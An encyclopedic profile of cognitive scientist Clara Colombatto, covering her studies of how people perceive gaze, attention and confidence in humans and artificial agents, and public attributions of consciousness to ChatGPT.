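# Clara Colombatto: career and research, from visual perception to beliefs about AI minds

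## Education, posts and the questions behind her research

Clara Colombatto is a cognitive scientist at the University of Waterloo in Ontario, Canada. She studies how people perceive the minds of others, including what they think another person is attending to, intending or feeling sure of, and which cues lead them to think so. Since the end of 2022 she has also studied how people perceive the minds of artificial agents, including large language models (LLMs), the text-trained systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Her work lies between vision science and social psychology. In most of her experiments, volunteers make quick judgements about simple displays or about decisions they have watched someone else make.

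### From Duke to Waterloo

Colombatto studied psychology at Duke University from 2011 to 2015, earning a Bachelor of Science. Her entry in Neurotree, an online family tree of researchers and their mentors, lists two research assistantships, one with Kait Clark and one with the Duke philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong. She has kept returning to morality, though it never became her main subject. In 2021 she co-authored a study in *Nature Human Behaviour* on moral dilemmas and trust in leaders during a global health crisis. That same year, according to the bibliographic record *Clara Colombatto*, she published a conference paper on how detecting a wish to persuade in a moral story affects readers' impression of the storyteller's character.

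In 2015 she moved to Yale for a PhD under Brian Scholl, a professor of psychology who directs the university's Perception & Cognition Laboratory, according to CuriosityU's *Brian Scholl*. Scholl had written his doctorate on objects and attention with Zenon Pylyshyn at Rutgers. He uses psychophysics, changing something small and measurable in a display and recording how the viewer's perception changes. Benjamin van Buren, Stefan Uddenberg and Yi-Chia Chen, whom Academic Tree's *Brian J. Scholl* lists among his other graduate students, became Colombatto's co-authors. Most of her early publications came from her research with this group on gaze, attention and intention. She published another paper with Chen and Scholl in 2024, after she had left Yale.

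Colombatto then did postdoctoral work at University College London (UCL) with Stephen Fleming, a cognitive neuroscientist who leads UCL's Metacognition Group (publisher's biography, Hachette, *Stephen M Fleming*). They were working together by 20 December 2022, when they preregistered the first of seven experiments on how confident people think humans and machines are, publicly recording their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting the data. All seven experiments appeared more than three years later in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026). Colombatto was still at UCL on 29 November 2023, when she gave a seminar in Brussels (Colombatto, 2023, *Perceiving perception and attending to attention*).

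She probably moved to Canada soon afterwards. In February and March 2024 she was collecting data for a study with two Microsoft researchers in Cambridge, England. A research ethics board at Waterloo had approved the study, and she was the only author with a Waterloo connection. By July 2024 she was recruiting participants, with the same board's approval, for a study of trust in ChatGPT, reported in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025).

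At Waterloo she is an assistant professor and runs the Vision and Cognition Lab. She also heads her department's cognitive research area, according to her University of Waterloo faculty profile, *Clara Colombatto*. Her study with the Microsoft researchers was supported by a grant that the three of them won from Microsoft Research's AI, Cognition, and the Economy programme. It was published as *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025). Both co-authors declare their employment at Microsoft, which sells generative AI tools, as a competing interest, though the results, discussed below, do not promote such tools.

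### Four terms

Social perception means picking up information about other people from what we see of them. A driver nearing a crossing sees a pedestrian glance at the car and concludes, without deliberate reasoning, that the pedestrian has noticed it and will wait. Infants already follow another person's gaze at ten months, and apes, monkeys, dogs and goats do something similar, according to research cited in *Head and body cues guide eye movements and facilitate target search*, a study of how people watch real-world videos.

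Mind perception is the wider notion of treating another being as having mental states, whether or not it has them. Someone who finds a chewed slipper and tells the cringing dog that it knows what it did is perceiving guilt in the dog. Each such judgement, like "this dog feels guilty" or "this chatbot remembers me", is an attribution. When psychologists ask people to rate how capable a being is of many different mental states, the ratings tend to fall into two groups. One covers thinking, such as reasoning, planning and memory, and the other covers feeling, such as happiness and fear. Colombatto and colleagues call these groups intelligence and experience. People can attribute a lot of one and little of the other to the same being, such as an LLM.

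Metacognition is monitoring and judging one's own thinking, as when a student leaves an exam certain about her answer to question three and uneasy about her answer to question seven. Psychologists call her well calibrated if she tends to be certain when she is right and uneasy when she is wrong. Other people can often tell how sure she is from her tone of voice or how long she takes to reply. Colombatto and Fleming call this everyday reading of other people's confidence "folk metacognition".

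Their experiments separate the confidence an observer attributes to an adviser from the confidence the observer has in the adviser. A patient can see that the doctor is sure of the diagnosis and still doubt it.

Phenomenal consciousness is having any subjective experience. A smoke alarm and a person in the kitchen can both detect burning toast, but presumably only the person experiences the smell.

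### Whether there is a mind, and why people think so

Whether a dog feels guilt is a different question from why its owner believes it does. *AI models as consciousness attributors*, a paper on how LLMs ascribe consciousness, calls the first kind of question ontological and the second attributional. Answering one need not answer the other, because the cues that sway human judgement need not accompany whatever makes a being conscious. For example, a program trained on enormous quantities of human writing will produce fluent sentences about its feelings when asked, whether or not it has any.

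Colombatto's research addresses the attributional question of whether people ascribe mental states to AI systems. In the trust study, she and her colleagues state that people's tendency to do so is independent of whether the systems have such states, and that scientists still dispute how far current systems are conscious. Her finding that many people attribute some degree of consciousness to ChatGPT is therefore evidence about what those people believe, not about whether ChatGPT is conscious.

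Experimenters have good reason to prefer the attributional question because they can answer it without a theory of consciousness. One way is to show people something that plainly has no mind and see whether they respond as if it had one, as Colombatto and her Yale colleagues did with simple geometric shapes that seemed to stare. Another is to keep an agent's behaviour the same and change only what participants believe about who is acting. Any difference in their ratings must then come from those beliefs. The confidence experiments she began with Fleming use this method.

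The separation is clearer for some mental states than for others, though. People who make a choice can also report how sure they were of it, and by comparing observers' guesses with these reports, Colombatto can sometimes show that observers misjudge confidence, and by how much. There is no agreed measure of consciousness in a machine, so she can study who attributes it, to what degree, and what else goes along with the attribution, but she cannot determine whether they are mistaken.

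### The programme at Waterloo

In her University of Waterloo profile, Colombatto says her earlier research showed that the visual system extracts other people's attention and intentions quickly, automatically and even unconsciously. She says these social cues then influence other processes, from memory and the sense of time to aesthetic preferences and moral judgements. She now studies how people perceive whether others are attentive rather than distracted or mind-wandering, and confident rather than uncertain or biased. She also studies how these perceptions might affect the perceiver's own attention and metacognition.

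Robots and AI come further down, under "other interests", next to bodily posture, trust between people and group decisions. All four of the publications she picks out as representative are papers with Scholl from 2020 to 2022, and none is about machines. Most of her papers from 2025 and 2026, however, concern AI or robots. Her own description suggests that this work extends her earlier research rather than marking a change of field, with machines as one more kind of agent whose attention or confidence people try to read. The Brussels seminar supports that reading. Colombatto argued there that people respond more to the mental states behind an eye or head movement than to the movement itself, and she presented her newer work on how people attribute confidence to others "when watching them act" as a continuation of that research.

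Two studies extend the programme to machines. In the first, the machine is only a tool, and the study measures the confidence of the people operating it. Colombatto co-wrote this paper, *Group Decision-Making in Robot Teleoperation* (Nguyen, Fleming and colleagues, 2025), with roboticists at Oxford and elsewhere. Each of the 100 volunteers completed 100 trials, steering two simulated robots through a narrow gap for six seconds each. The robots looked identical, but one responded to the controls after 50 milliseconds and the other after 70 to 150. In each trial, the volunteers said which robot responded faster and rated how sure they were on a scale from 1 to 4.

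The researchers kept the data of 80 volunteers and afterwards used a computer to pair them in all 3,160 possible combinations. When the two members of a pair had disagreed about the same delays, the computer took the answer of whoever was more confident. Choices made this way were more accurate than those of the better member of the pair. The gain was larger when the two were about equally skilled and when their combined confidence tracked their accuracy more closely, which makes sense because the rule relies on confidence ratings. Each volunteer appears in 79 pairs, so a statistical test that treats the pairs as independent makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The volunteers also never conferred with a partner, so the study leaves open what happens when two operators can hear each other hesitate.

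Microsoft Research funded the second study, which looked at advice from AI. Colombatto and colleagues asked people to write plans for four events: a staff retreat, a recruitment open house, a camping trip and a dinner party. Before and after each plan, participants rated their confidence in themselves and in the AI from 1 to 7. In the first experiment, 200 people could choose whether to ask for the AI's advice. In the second, with 300 people, the researchers randomly chose who would see advice on the second and third events. ChatGPT had written the advice beforehand, and it was the same for everyone. The researchers had removed important steps from it without telling participants. In the second experiment, for instance, the camping plan left out reserving a campsite and preparing meals. The most complete plan for each event earned a ten-dollar bonus, which gave participants a reason to notice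 the missing steps.

People who received AI advice in the second experiment wrote fuller plans, covering 55.5 per cent of the points in a model answer, against 43.5 per cent for those who worked alone. But they included only about 18 per cent of the steps that the researchers had cut from the advice, while people working alone thought of about 25 per cent. Much of the extra completeness came from copying. A quarter of the plans written with advice were more than 80 per cent similar to the AI's text. In the first experiment, where people had asked for the advice themselves, more than half were that similar.

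People who asked for advice tended to have started with more confidence in the AI and less in themselves. Seeing the advice then raised their confidence in the AI, and because this also happened when people were randomly assigned to see it, the advice itself must be the cause. Colombatto and colleagues conclude that the advice also raised people's confidence in themselves, but the evidence for this is weaker. In the second experiment, average self-confidence after the task was the same with advice as without it. People who relied more on the AI's text did report more self-confidence afterwards, but the relationship only just reached statistical significance.

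The set-up also differed from ordinary use. Participants could not write their own prompts or ask follow-up questions, and the text came from an early 2024 version of GPT-4, so the figures provide little evidence about how people work with the much stronger systems of late 2026. Any effect the advice had on confidence was short-lived. On the fourth event, which everyone planned without help, people who had seen advice on the previous two were no more confident in themselves than those who had not, and their confidence in the AI did not reliably differ either.

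## Yale research on how people see attention and intention in others

Colombatto claims, based on her experiments at Yale, that vision registers other people's attention and intentions quickly, automatically and sometimes without awareness. Speed and automaticity are fairly easy to test, because an experimenter can time people's reactions to a gaze they have no reason to follow. Testing for unawareness requires a way to hide a face from someone looking straight at it. Showing that vision responds to attention and intention themselves is harder, because they nearly always come with a visible feature, such as a turning head or a wide pupil, that might produce the effect on its own.

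### Gaze cueing and gaze deflection

Gaze cueing is the tendency to shift one's attention to where another person seems to be looking. In the standard experiment, which Morillo-Mendez, Stower and colleagues (2023) describe in *Can the robot "see" what I see?*, a volunteer watches a pair of eyes in the middle of a screen. The eyes turn left or right, a target appears on one side, and the volunteer presses a key as fast as possible to identify or locate it. The target is equally likely to appear on either side, so following the gaze does not help, but people still tend to respond faster when the eyes have turned towards the target. The effect is small. In their version, which used a robot instead of eyes on a screen, responses took roughly 620 milliseconds, and the median advantage for the side the robot looked at was 13 milliseconds.

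A viewer who responds faster might be reacting to the direction of the other person's eyes, much as to an arrow, or to the fact that the person has apparently found something worth looking at. The two normally go together, but Colombatto, Chen and Scholl (2020) studied a familiar exception in *Gaze deflection reveals how gaze cueing is tuned to extract the mind*. A train passenger is secretly watching a stranger, and when the stranger looks up, the passenger immediately turns to the window without wanting to look at anything there. Colombatto and her co-authors call this gaze deflection.

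According to Schmitz and Einhäuser (2023), in *Effects of interpreting a dynamic geometric cue as gaze on attention allocation*, participants saw the people in the displays from behind and inferred where they were looking from the way their heads turned. Some turns looked like ordinary, intentional looks, and others looked like the passenger's turn to the window. The movement was identical, so if participants had been reacting only to it, both kinds of turn should have shifted their attention equally, but the deflected turns were much less effective. In their own summary, reprinted by MindBlog (2020), the Yale researchers call gaze cueing "far weaker" for such displays and conclude that it depends on the mind that viewers perceive behind the eyes.

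Matching the movements is a strong control because it rules out any explanation based on how fast or how far the head turns. Something else in the display must still differ, or viewers could not tell a deflected look from an intentional one. The evidence therefore depends on how well everything around the turn was matched, and Colombatto and colleagues report that the difference remained when they controlled for low-level visual properties. Deflected looks still had some effect, so movement may account for part of the result, with perceived intention adding to it.

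### Seeing attention before seeing a face

Colombatto and Scholl used continuous flash suppression to test whether vision registers another person's attention before the viewer is aware of seeing anyone. In this technique, one eye is shown a stream of bright, rapidly changing patterns while the other is shown a still picture, such as a face. At first the viewer sees only the patterns. Eventually the face becomes visible, and the viewer presses a key when they notice any part of it.

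If one kind of face regularly becomes visible sooner than another, this suggests that the visual system distinguished them while both were still invisible. But people press the key only after the picture has begun to emerge, so the difference could instead arise then, if they recognise or report one kind more readily from its first visible fragment.

Earlier experiments of this type had shown that faces looking straight at the viewer reach awareness faster than faces looking away. But the effect might have come from the unusual visual pattern of eyes, which have a dark iris against a white background. Colombatto, van Buren and Scholl (2021), in *Hidden intentions*, therefore removed the eyes and then the whole face in five experiments. Mouth shapes directed at the viewer reached awareness faster than those turned aside. Large numbers of randomly scattered cones also reached awareness faster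 when they all pointed at the viewer than when they all pointed elsewhere.

Further experiments ruled out two simpler explanations. One was that a cone is easier to detect head-on because it looks more symmetrical than it does from an angle. The other was that viewers were readier to press the key for one kind of display. The researchers suggest that what psychologists have called eye contact effects may really be effects of "mind contact", the sense of being the object of someone's attention.

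The cones are good evidence that the effect does not require eyes or a face, but weaker evidence that it depends on perceiving a mind. Colombatto and her co-authors think a field of cones pointing at the viewer looks intentional, and they may well be right. But a visual system that prioritized anything pointing at the viewer would produce the same result, since a sharp object aimed at one's face is worth noticing whether or not anybody is aiming it. Controls for symmetry and response bias do not distinguish between these two explanations.

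The second set of awareness experiments tested a much subtler cue, pupil size. Pupils widen when people are emotionally aroused, thinking hard or paying attention, so psychologists often measure them. Colombatto and Scholl (2021), in *Unconscious pupillometry*, asked whether the visual system makes similar use of other people's pupils. Young (2022) describes the experiments in *We unconsciously pay more attention to someone who has dilated pupils*, an article for the British Psychological Society. Sixty students took part across the experiments. In the two main ones, they saw pictures of the face and upper body of two men and two women, whose pupils the researchers had digitally made large or small.

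Participants became aware of faces sooner when the pupils were large. To test whether they were simply responding to bigger dark spots, Colombatto and Scholl cut out the same pupils and pasted them elsewhere in the picture, as a pair of shirt buttons in one experiment and as a single mole near the mouth in the other. The size of the buttons or mole, which varied independently of the size of the real pupils, made no difference to how soon participants saw the face, even though a large mole stood out against the skin. By contrast, only two participants said afterwards that they had noticed anything different about the eyes. One thought the eye colour had changed, and the other said that some people "looked more intense".

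Participants found the faces with large pupils less attractive, so Colombatto and Scholl ruled out the possibility that people noticed these faces sooner because they were appealing. They also ruled out differences in contrast and a tendency to attend to particular parts of the picture.

They call the effect "attentional contagion", in which one person's attentive state leads another person to attend to them. The name is somewhat stronger than what the experiments measured, which was how soon a face became visible. They did not test whether viewers then became more attentive in general, as the word "contagion" might suggest. Wide pupils are also an ambiguous sign of attention, since fear or mental arithmetic can widen them too. The buttons and moles show that the dark disc has to be in an eye, but a visual system that had merely learned to favour wide pupils, without registering anything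 about attention, would produce the same result. These experiments had no counterpart to the cones, which would have to be a sign of heightened attention that did not involve eyes.

Colombatto and Scholl also studied which features make a face look attentive. Their *Attending to attention*, listed in Colombatto's University of Waterloo profile, used reverse correlation. In this method, researchers alter faces at random, collect viewers' judgements of them and work back to the features that influenced those judgements.

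In 2024 Colombatto, Chen and Scholl published *Perceived gaze dynamics in social interactions* in *Cognition*. As its full title states, the way people's gazes seem to shift during an interaction can also change the order in which a viewer perceives events, in some cases reversing it. Beliefs about causes can have a similar influence. People watching a short animation sometimes see a cause before its effect when the effect actually appeared first. The gaze result widens the claim about vision considerably, because it would mean that where someone is looking affects even a perception as basic as which event came first.

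### Minds, movements and arrows

Arrows shift people's attention much as eyes do, even though arrows have no attention or intentions. Galfano, Dalmaso and colleagues (2012), in *Eye gaze cannot be ignored (but neither can arrows)*, told participants with complete certainty where the next target would appear, so they had no reason to use any other cue. A gaze or an arrow pointing the wrong way still interfered with their responses, and to a similar degree. In *The visual processing of social interactions*, an eye-tracking study presented to the Vision Sciences Society, viewers looked more at the space between two people when the people faced each other. They did the same with two arrows, and the effect began earlier. The researchers suggest that attention to social interactions may rest on a general response to direction.

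Similar effects can have different causes, though. Schmitz and Einhäuser cite a patient with brain damage who had trouble following gaze but followed arrows normally. The gaze deflection study is also less open to this objection than most, because it compared one head turn with another. If a turning head works only as an arrow does, it is unclear why the same turn has a much weaker effect when the person seems to be looking away out of embarrassment.

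Movement is the other simple possible explanation, and Schmitz and Einhäuser tested it. Their 42 participants watched a blue disc with two red vertical lines that slid left or right for an eighth of a second. A black target then appeared on one side, independently of the lines' direction. Participants responded about 14 milliseconds faster when the lines had moved towards the target. Nothing about the disc suggested a head at this stage, so movement alone was enough to shift attention.

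The researchers then tried to get participants to see the disc as a head. They showed some participants a 47-second video of a figure walking down a corridor and glancing at black spots on the walls. The figure wore a helmet that, seen from behind, looked like the disc. When a head turns, lines on the back of it move in the opposite direction to the face. Participants who now saw the disc as a head should therefore have had their attention drawn in the direction opposite to the lines' motion.

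The expected change appeared only when the groups swapped videos, not after the first group had watched the video. Participants who had just seen the helmet then had an advantage of about 10 milliseconds for the side the lines moved towards, compared with about 17 for the others, a difference that only just reached statistical significance. The imagined gaze never outweighed the movement, even though most participants spontaneously mentioned the likeness between the disc and the helmet. The experiment gives some support to Colombatto's claim that seeing a thing as a head changes its effect on attention, but it suggests that the change is small and slow to develop when the visible movement points the other way. The deflection study found a larger role for interpretation partly because its movements were the same in both conditions and so could not work against it.

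Other researchers have kept the gaze the same and changed what the gazer can see, by closing or covering the eyes or putting up a barrier. If cueing depends on perceiving a mind that sees the target, it should weaken or disappear when the gazer cannot see. Morillo-Mendez and colleagues report conflicting results, with cueing weakening in some experiments, disappearing in some, and staying the same in others. Schmitz and Einhäuser describe an experiment by Kingstone and colleagues that used two identical face masks pointing in opposite directions. Viewers had to work out which mask was the face and which was the back of the head. Knowing which way the person was looking did not shift their attention, which suggests that attributing a gaze is not enough without a clear visible direction.

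Morillo-Mendez and colleagues ran their own version with a small humanoid robot sitting between two screens. The robot turned its head towards one screen, and a letter appeared on one or the other about a quarter of a second after the turn began. For half of the session, barriers blocked the robot's view of the screens. Among the 46 people in the analysis, the median cueing effect fell from 13 milliseconds without the barriers to 9 with them. Most of the effect therefore remained when the robot could not have seen the letter, and the statistical evidence for the drop was modest. The barriers also changed the scene, so they may have impeded the participants' shift of attention regardless of what they believed about the robot.

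Cole and colleagues have proposed a theory that would explain much of this disagreement. As Morillo-Mendez and colleagues summarise it, people learn from long experience to follow a gaze, and then do so automatically. Beliefs about what the other person can see have little influence when the eyes are in plain view, but more when the direction of the gaze is uncertain. Experiments with covered eyes have tended to find that such beliefs have an influence, while those with real people or clear images of uncovered eyes have tended not to. In the gaze deflection study, participants saw heads from behind, with no eyes visible. On Cole's theory, a perceived intention should matter most in these conditions, and the same embarrassed turn might do more to direct viewers' attention if they could see the person's eyes.

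More recent experiments have tried to measure the effects of gaze direction and mental content separately. Mayrand, Capozzi and Ristic (2024), in *Gaze communicates both cue direction and agent mental states*, used displays in which the direction of a figure's gaze either matched or did not match what the figure could perceive. People performed worse when the two did not match, and the separate effects were more pronounced for a human-like avatar than for an arrow. Viewers also differ in how they respond to gaze. Morgan, Smith and Freeth (2021), in *Gaze cueing, mental States, and the effect of autistic traits*, had people look for changes in a display after a gaze cue. Those with few autistic traits were more accurate after a helpful cue if they believed the gazer could see.

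Belief can change the effect even when the display stays the same. Morillo-Mendez and colleagues cite work by Wykowska and colleagues, who used instructions to discourage participants from treating the figure they saw as an agent with a mind. Cueing became weaker for both human faces and robots.

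## Metacognition at University College London and the first studies of AI

Most of Colombatto's Yale experiments changed something viewers could see, such as the turn of a head or the size of a pupil. At UCL, she and Fleming kept the visible behaviour constant and changed only who viewers thought was producing it. They studied confidence, a mental state with no single outward sign comparable to the direction of the eyes.

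Confidence helps people decide whose answer to use when they disagree. Nguyen and colleagues describe an experiment by Bahrami and colleagues in which pairs of people judged which of two brief displays contained an odd item, and talked it over when they disagreed. Two people with equally good eyesight did better together than either did alone, provided they could communicate freely. Bahrami attributed this to people's ability to monitor their own accuracy and tell each other how sure they are. Colombatto and Fleming reason that confidence should matter just as much when one partner is a machine. But machines rarely provide confidence estimates, and the estimates they do provide sometimes don't reflect their accuracy, so users have to guess.

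### The turn to machines

In comments quoted in HotHardware's *The Confidence Trap*, Colombatto gave a general reason for her interest in AI. She said that people increasingly rely on AI for advice, much as they rely on one another, but without the cues that tell them how sure a human adviser is. The notes to an October 2025 episode of PRISM's podcast *Exploring Machine Consciousness* describe her as studying how habits of perceiving minds "spill over to nonhuman agents, from bouncing triangles to large language models".

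The first experiment, on the confidence people see in a robot, may have grown out of the two researchers' earlier interests, though neither source explains what prompted it. Colombatto had already shown that people respond to plain geometric shapes as if they had intentions. Fleming had co-authored a 2012 study of how people infer someone's subjective state by watching them act, and in 2021 he wrote an article for the *Financial Times* headed "What separates humans from AI? It's doubt". ChatGPT was probably not the trigger, because OpenAI released it only three weeks before Colombatto and Fleming preregistered the experiment on 20 December 2022, and by then they had already collected pilot data from 18 people.

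They preregistered four more experiments by the end of April 2023 and released a preprint that year, *Illusions of Confidence in Artificial Systems*. The last two experiments followed in April and September 2024, when Colombatto was at Waterloo, and a later version of the preprint included all seven. *Communications Psychology* published the work on 22 April 2026 under a new title, which names beliefs about accuracy as the cause. Most of the evidence for that cause comes from the experiments added in 2024.

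### Watching a person and a robot

The researchers analysed data from 113 volunteers in the first experiment, each of whom began by doing the task themselves. Two squares of random black and white dots appeared side by side, and one also contained a faint patch of slanted stripes. The volunteer chose a square and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The program made the stripes fainter when the volunteer did well and clearer when they did badly, until the volunteer was right about 60 to 75 per cent of the time.

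The volunteers then watched two agents do the same task. The instructions described one as another participant and the other as a robot, and a picture showed each from behind, as if facing the squares. When the agent chose a square, a highlight appeared around it. The volunteer then rated how confident the agent had been, again from 0 to 100. Each volunteer watched 88 choices by each agent.

Both agents were simulations. For each volunteer, the program took data from one of 20 people who had done the task earlier and calculated how often that person was right and how quickly they responded at each level of difficulty. It then generated the choices of both the "person" and the "robot" from the same figures. The two did not match on every trial, but any differences in speed or accuracy were due to chance.

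On average, volunteers rated the robot's confidence at 54.18 and the person's at 45.65. They also thought the robot was more competent and, by a smaller margin, more trustworthy. Colombatto and Fleming call the gap in confidence ratings an illusion of confidence in AI.

Volunteers did, however, attribute more confidence to fast choices than to slow ones, and more to correct choices (55.31) than to wrong ones (44.59). They also combined these cues with the difficulty of the task. Clearer stripes led to higher ratings when the agent was right and slightly lower ones when it was wrong, presumably because an agent is more likely to notice a mistake on an easy trial. People's ratings of their own confidence show the same pattern.

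Colombatto and Fleming expected people with good insight into their own accuracy to be better at judging other agents too. They measured insight by how well a volunteer's confidence separated their own right answers from wrong ones, and skill at judging others by how sharply the volunteer's ratings distinguished the agents' right and wrong choices as difficulty changed. The two measures were unrelated (r = −0.06). The researchers conclude that people can judge someone else's confidence from behaviour alone, without drawing on their own metacognition. The result counts against a strong link, but each volunteer saw only a few dozen mistakes by each agent, and imprecise individual scores can make a modest correlation hard to detect.

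"Illusion" is a fair word in that nothing in the agents' behaviour justified treating them differently, but it is less clear which rating was mistaken. The main analysis compares the robot with the person, and the same gap would appear if volunteers had judged the robot about right and underrated the person. The robot also had no confidence of its own for volunteers to judge correctly or incorrectly. The program assigned it a figure based on the ratings of the human whose data it was using.

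### Changing the machine and the task

Five of the seven experiments asked for confidence ratings of both a machine and a person. The table gives the average ratings.

| What participants watched | Preregistered | People analysed | Machine | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding stripes: a robot with human-like behaviour | 20 December 2022 | 113 | 54.18 | 45.65 |
| Finding stripes: a robot with machine-like behaviour | 8 February 2023 | 109 | 64.15 | 52.08 |
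| Finding stripes: a "computer algorithm", with no pictures | 8 March 2023 | 56 | 56.83 | 48.04 |
| Comparing the populations of countries | 20 March 2023 | 59 | 63.15 | 59.12 |
| Recognising emotions in faces | 14 April 2024 | 60 | 69.9 | 70.3 |

The first robot behaved like a human, with hesitations copied from real people, which might have affected how volunteers saw it. In February 2023, Colombatto and Fleming therefore based the agents' accuracy on a neural network trained to find the stripes and had the agents respond in about a quarter of a second, with little variation. The gap widened to 12 points. Part of the increase may have come from the human side of the comparison, since it is hard to believe that a person would answer so quickly and consistently.

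The picture of a robot could also have suggested something about its abilities. The next experiment removed the pictures and called the machine a computer algorithm, so the agents differed only in their labels. The gap was still nearly nine points.

For the general knowledge experiment, ten people had earlier judged which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. Participants watched a replay of one person's 176 answers, each randomly attributed to another participant or to an algorithm. This matched the agents more closely than before, because the answers and response times under both labels came from a real person. The algorithm's advantage shrank to four points and was only just statistically significant (p = 0.036).

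That figure probably overstates the strength of the evidence. The statistical model accounted for some participants giving higher ratings than others overall, but not for some favouring the machine more than others did. Omitting that variation tends to make an average difference look too certain. The large gaps in the stripe experiments recurred in three separate samples, so they are unlikely to depend on this modelling choice. The general knowledge result lacks such replication, although participants in that study also rated the algorithm more competent and more trustworthy, in comparisons that used one score per person.

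### Taking the machine's advice

In the fifth experiment, 52 people looked for the stripes themselves, made a choice and then saw an adviser's choice. They could keep their answer or change it. The adviser was either "another participant" or "a computer algorithm", and the researchers again made the two equally accurate.

Participants and advisers disagreed on 36 per cent of trials, and participants changed their answer in about 30 per cent of those disagreements. They were more likely to do so when the stripes were faint and when their first answer had been wrong. The odds of changing an answer were about 3.9 times as high when the advice came from the algorithm as when it came from the human adviser (an effect of 1.37 in log odds). For example, someone who changed their answer in one out of five disagreements with the human adviser would do so in about half of their disagreements with the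 algorithm.

This is the paper's most practically important result, because it concerns what people do as well as what they say. It shows that a label can change whose advice people take. Colombatto and Fleming suggest that attributed confidence affects whether people take advice, but participants in this experiment never rated the advisers' confidence. They may have followed the algorithm simply because they expected it to be right, without thinking about how sure it was.

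### Where the illusion comes from

Colombatto and Fleming suspected that people attribute more confidence to machines because they expect machines to be better at the task. If so, the gap should shrink where people expect less of machines. In the emotion experiment, participants watched an agent decide whether a face showed fear, anger, disgust, happiness, sadness or surprise. On average, they rated the person and the algorithm as almost equally confident and about equally competent.

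The order in which people saw the agents did affect their ratings: in each group, the agent seen second was rated about four points higher. People who saw the algorithm first rated it 68.86 and the person 73.19, while those who saw the person first rated the person 67.42 and the algorithm 71.00. Colombatto and Fleming explain the second result by participants' surprise at some of the human choices, which several mentioned afterwards. On this account, seeing people make mistakes raised participants' opinion of the algorithm. But ratings also rose as people watched more faces, and a general upward drift would explain both results without any change in what people thought of humans or machines.

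The lack of an overall gap also has several possible explanations. Participants may have considered machines no better than people at reading emotions. Or, as Colombatto and Fleming suggest, they may have paid more attention to what they could see, such as response times, which were the same for both agents. The researchers did not measure what participants expected beforehand, so the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

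The final experiment tested the explanation by creating the expectation. Its 57 participants watched two algorithms, A and B, look for the stripes, and learned after each choice whether it was correct. One algorithm was right 79 per cent of the time and the other 54 per cent. In the second phase, the researchers secretly made both algorithms right about 65 per cent of the time and stopped giving feedback. Participants still attributed more confidence to the algorithm that had done better earlier (58.88 versus 55.13).

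Since the researchers controlled which algorithm did well at first, this is good evidence that beliefs about an agent's ability can cause people to see more confidence in it. The illusion also looks less like a lapse of reasoning, because an agent with a better record usually has more reason to be confident, and nobody had told participants that the record no longer applied. People who overestimate an AI's confidence may likewise be reasoning sensibly from a mistaken belief about how good it is.

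It is less clear whether such beliefs explain the whole gap between humans and machines. In the final experiment, which compared two algorithms, a difference of 25 percentage points in past accuracy produced a difference of less than four points in attributed confidence. The gaps between machines and people in the stripe experiments were two to three times as large. Colombatto and Fleming say other influences may contribute, including a general tendency to see AI as more confident and an assumption that machines reach answers by logic while people use intuition. But they suspect that beliefs about how an agent decides matter mainly because they change how accurate people expect it to be.

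In the first experiment, the gap was largest at the start of each set of trials and then narrowed, especially for people who had watched the person first. This fits the idea that participants arrived with high expectations of the robot and lowered them when they saw it make mistakes. Participants received occasional feedback on how well they were guessing the agents' confidence, but it did not tell them whether their guesses were too high or too low, so Colombatto and Fleming think it unlikely that the feedback caused the change.

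### From simulated agents to real ones

The researchers recruited all the participants online. They were fluent English speakers with an average age in the low thirties, and 87 of the 113 people in the first experiment were men. Samples of 50 to 60 are reasonable when everyone rates both agents many times, but they are too small to show much about how the illusion varies between people. Colombatto and Fleming also point out that labels such as "robot" and "algorithm" can bring different machines to mind. They had matched the agents' ability to the participants' own, and they speculate that experts would see less confidence in an agent because they would catch more of its mistakes.

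The agents were also much simpler than the systems people now consult. They picked a square, a country or an emotion and never produced a sentence, although HotHardware presented the research as being about "smooth-talking AI". A chatbot's wording can suggest confidence or doubt, and this might influence users more than their general assumptions about machines.

Flamino, Modi and colleagues used a setting closer to conversation in *Testing the Limits of Large Language Models in Debating Humans* (2024). Students debated by text message which diet best combined nutrition with concern for the climate. Some of their partners were agents running on GPT-4 and Llama 2, but the students learned this only at the end. They rated human partners as more confident than the agents, the reverse of the illusion. The two findings are compatible, because students who did not know they were talking to a machine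 could not apply their beliefs about machines. The researchers had also assigned each agent a level of confidence as part of its persona, and both models are now old, so the result is weak evidence of how confident current chatbots seem.

Mark Steyvers and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, found that people generally overestimate the accuracy of real answers from large language models, according to UC Irvine's *People overestimate reliability of AI-assisted language tools* (2025). If beliefs about accuracy drive attributed confidence, people who overrate a chatbot's accuracy should also overrate its confidence. The event-planning study that Colombatto later ran with Microsoft researchers used text from ChatGPT, but the researchers asked participants how much confidence they had in the AI, not how confident it seemed.

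Colombatto and Fleming propose that AI systems should report their overall accuracy and their confidence in each answer. A system could also warn users when a fast reply might make it seem more confident than it is. But Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) found in *Too Sure for Our Own Good* that low or poorly calibrated confidence led users to reject even accurate suggestions. The title of *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) indicates that people can also wrongly dismiss an AI that confidently accuses someone. In an interview quoted by HotHardware, Colombatto said that finding out which signals are most helpful and trustworthy will be "an important direction for future research".

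## Public beliefs about AI consciousness and their link to trust

In July 2023, soon after the first confidence experiments, Colombatto and Fleming asked 300 US adults whether ChatGPT has subjective experiences. The sample roughly matched the US population in age and gender. After reading a short description of ChatGPT, participants rated how capable they thought it was of phenomenal consciousness, from 1 (clearly has no subjective experiences) to 100 (clearly has them). *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2024) reports that 67 per cent chose a number above 1 and that the mean rating across the whole sample was 25.56.

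Participants also rated ChatGPT on other capacities, such as planning, reasoning and feeling emotions. Those who rated it as more conscious tended to credit it with more of the mental states associated with having experiences, so they were probably not choosing their ratings at random.

Frequent users gave higher ratings. Colombatto told McKenzie (2024), in *Tool or conscious entity?*, an interview for a Waterloo campus newspaper, that she and Fleming had expected regular users to come to see ChatGPT as a tool. She was also surprised that people attributed consciousness to something they had never seen and that, unlike Siri, had no voice.

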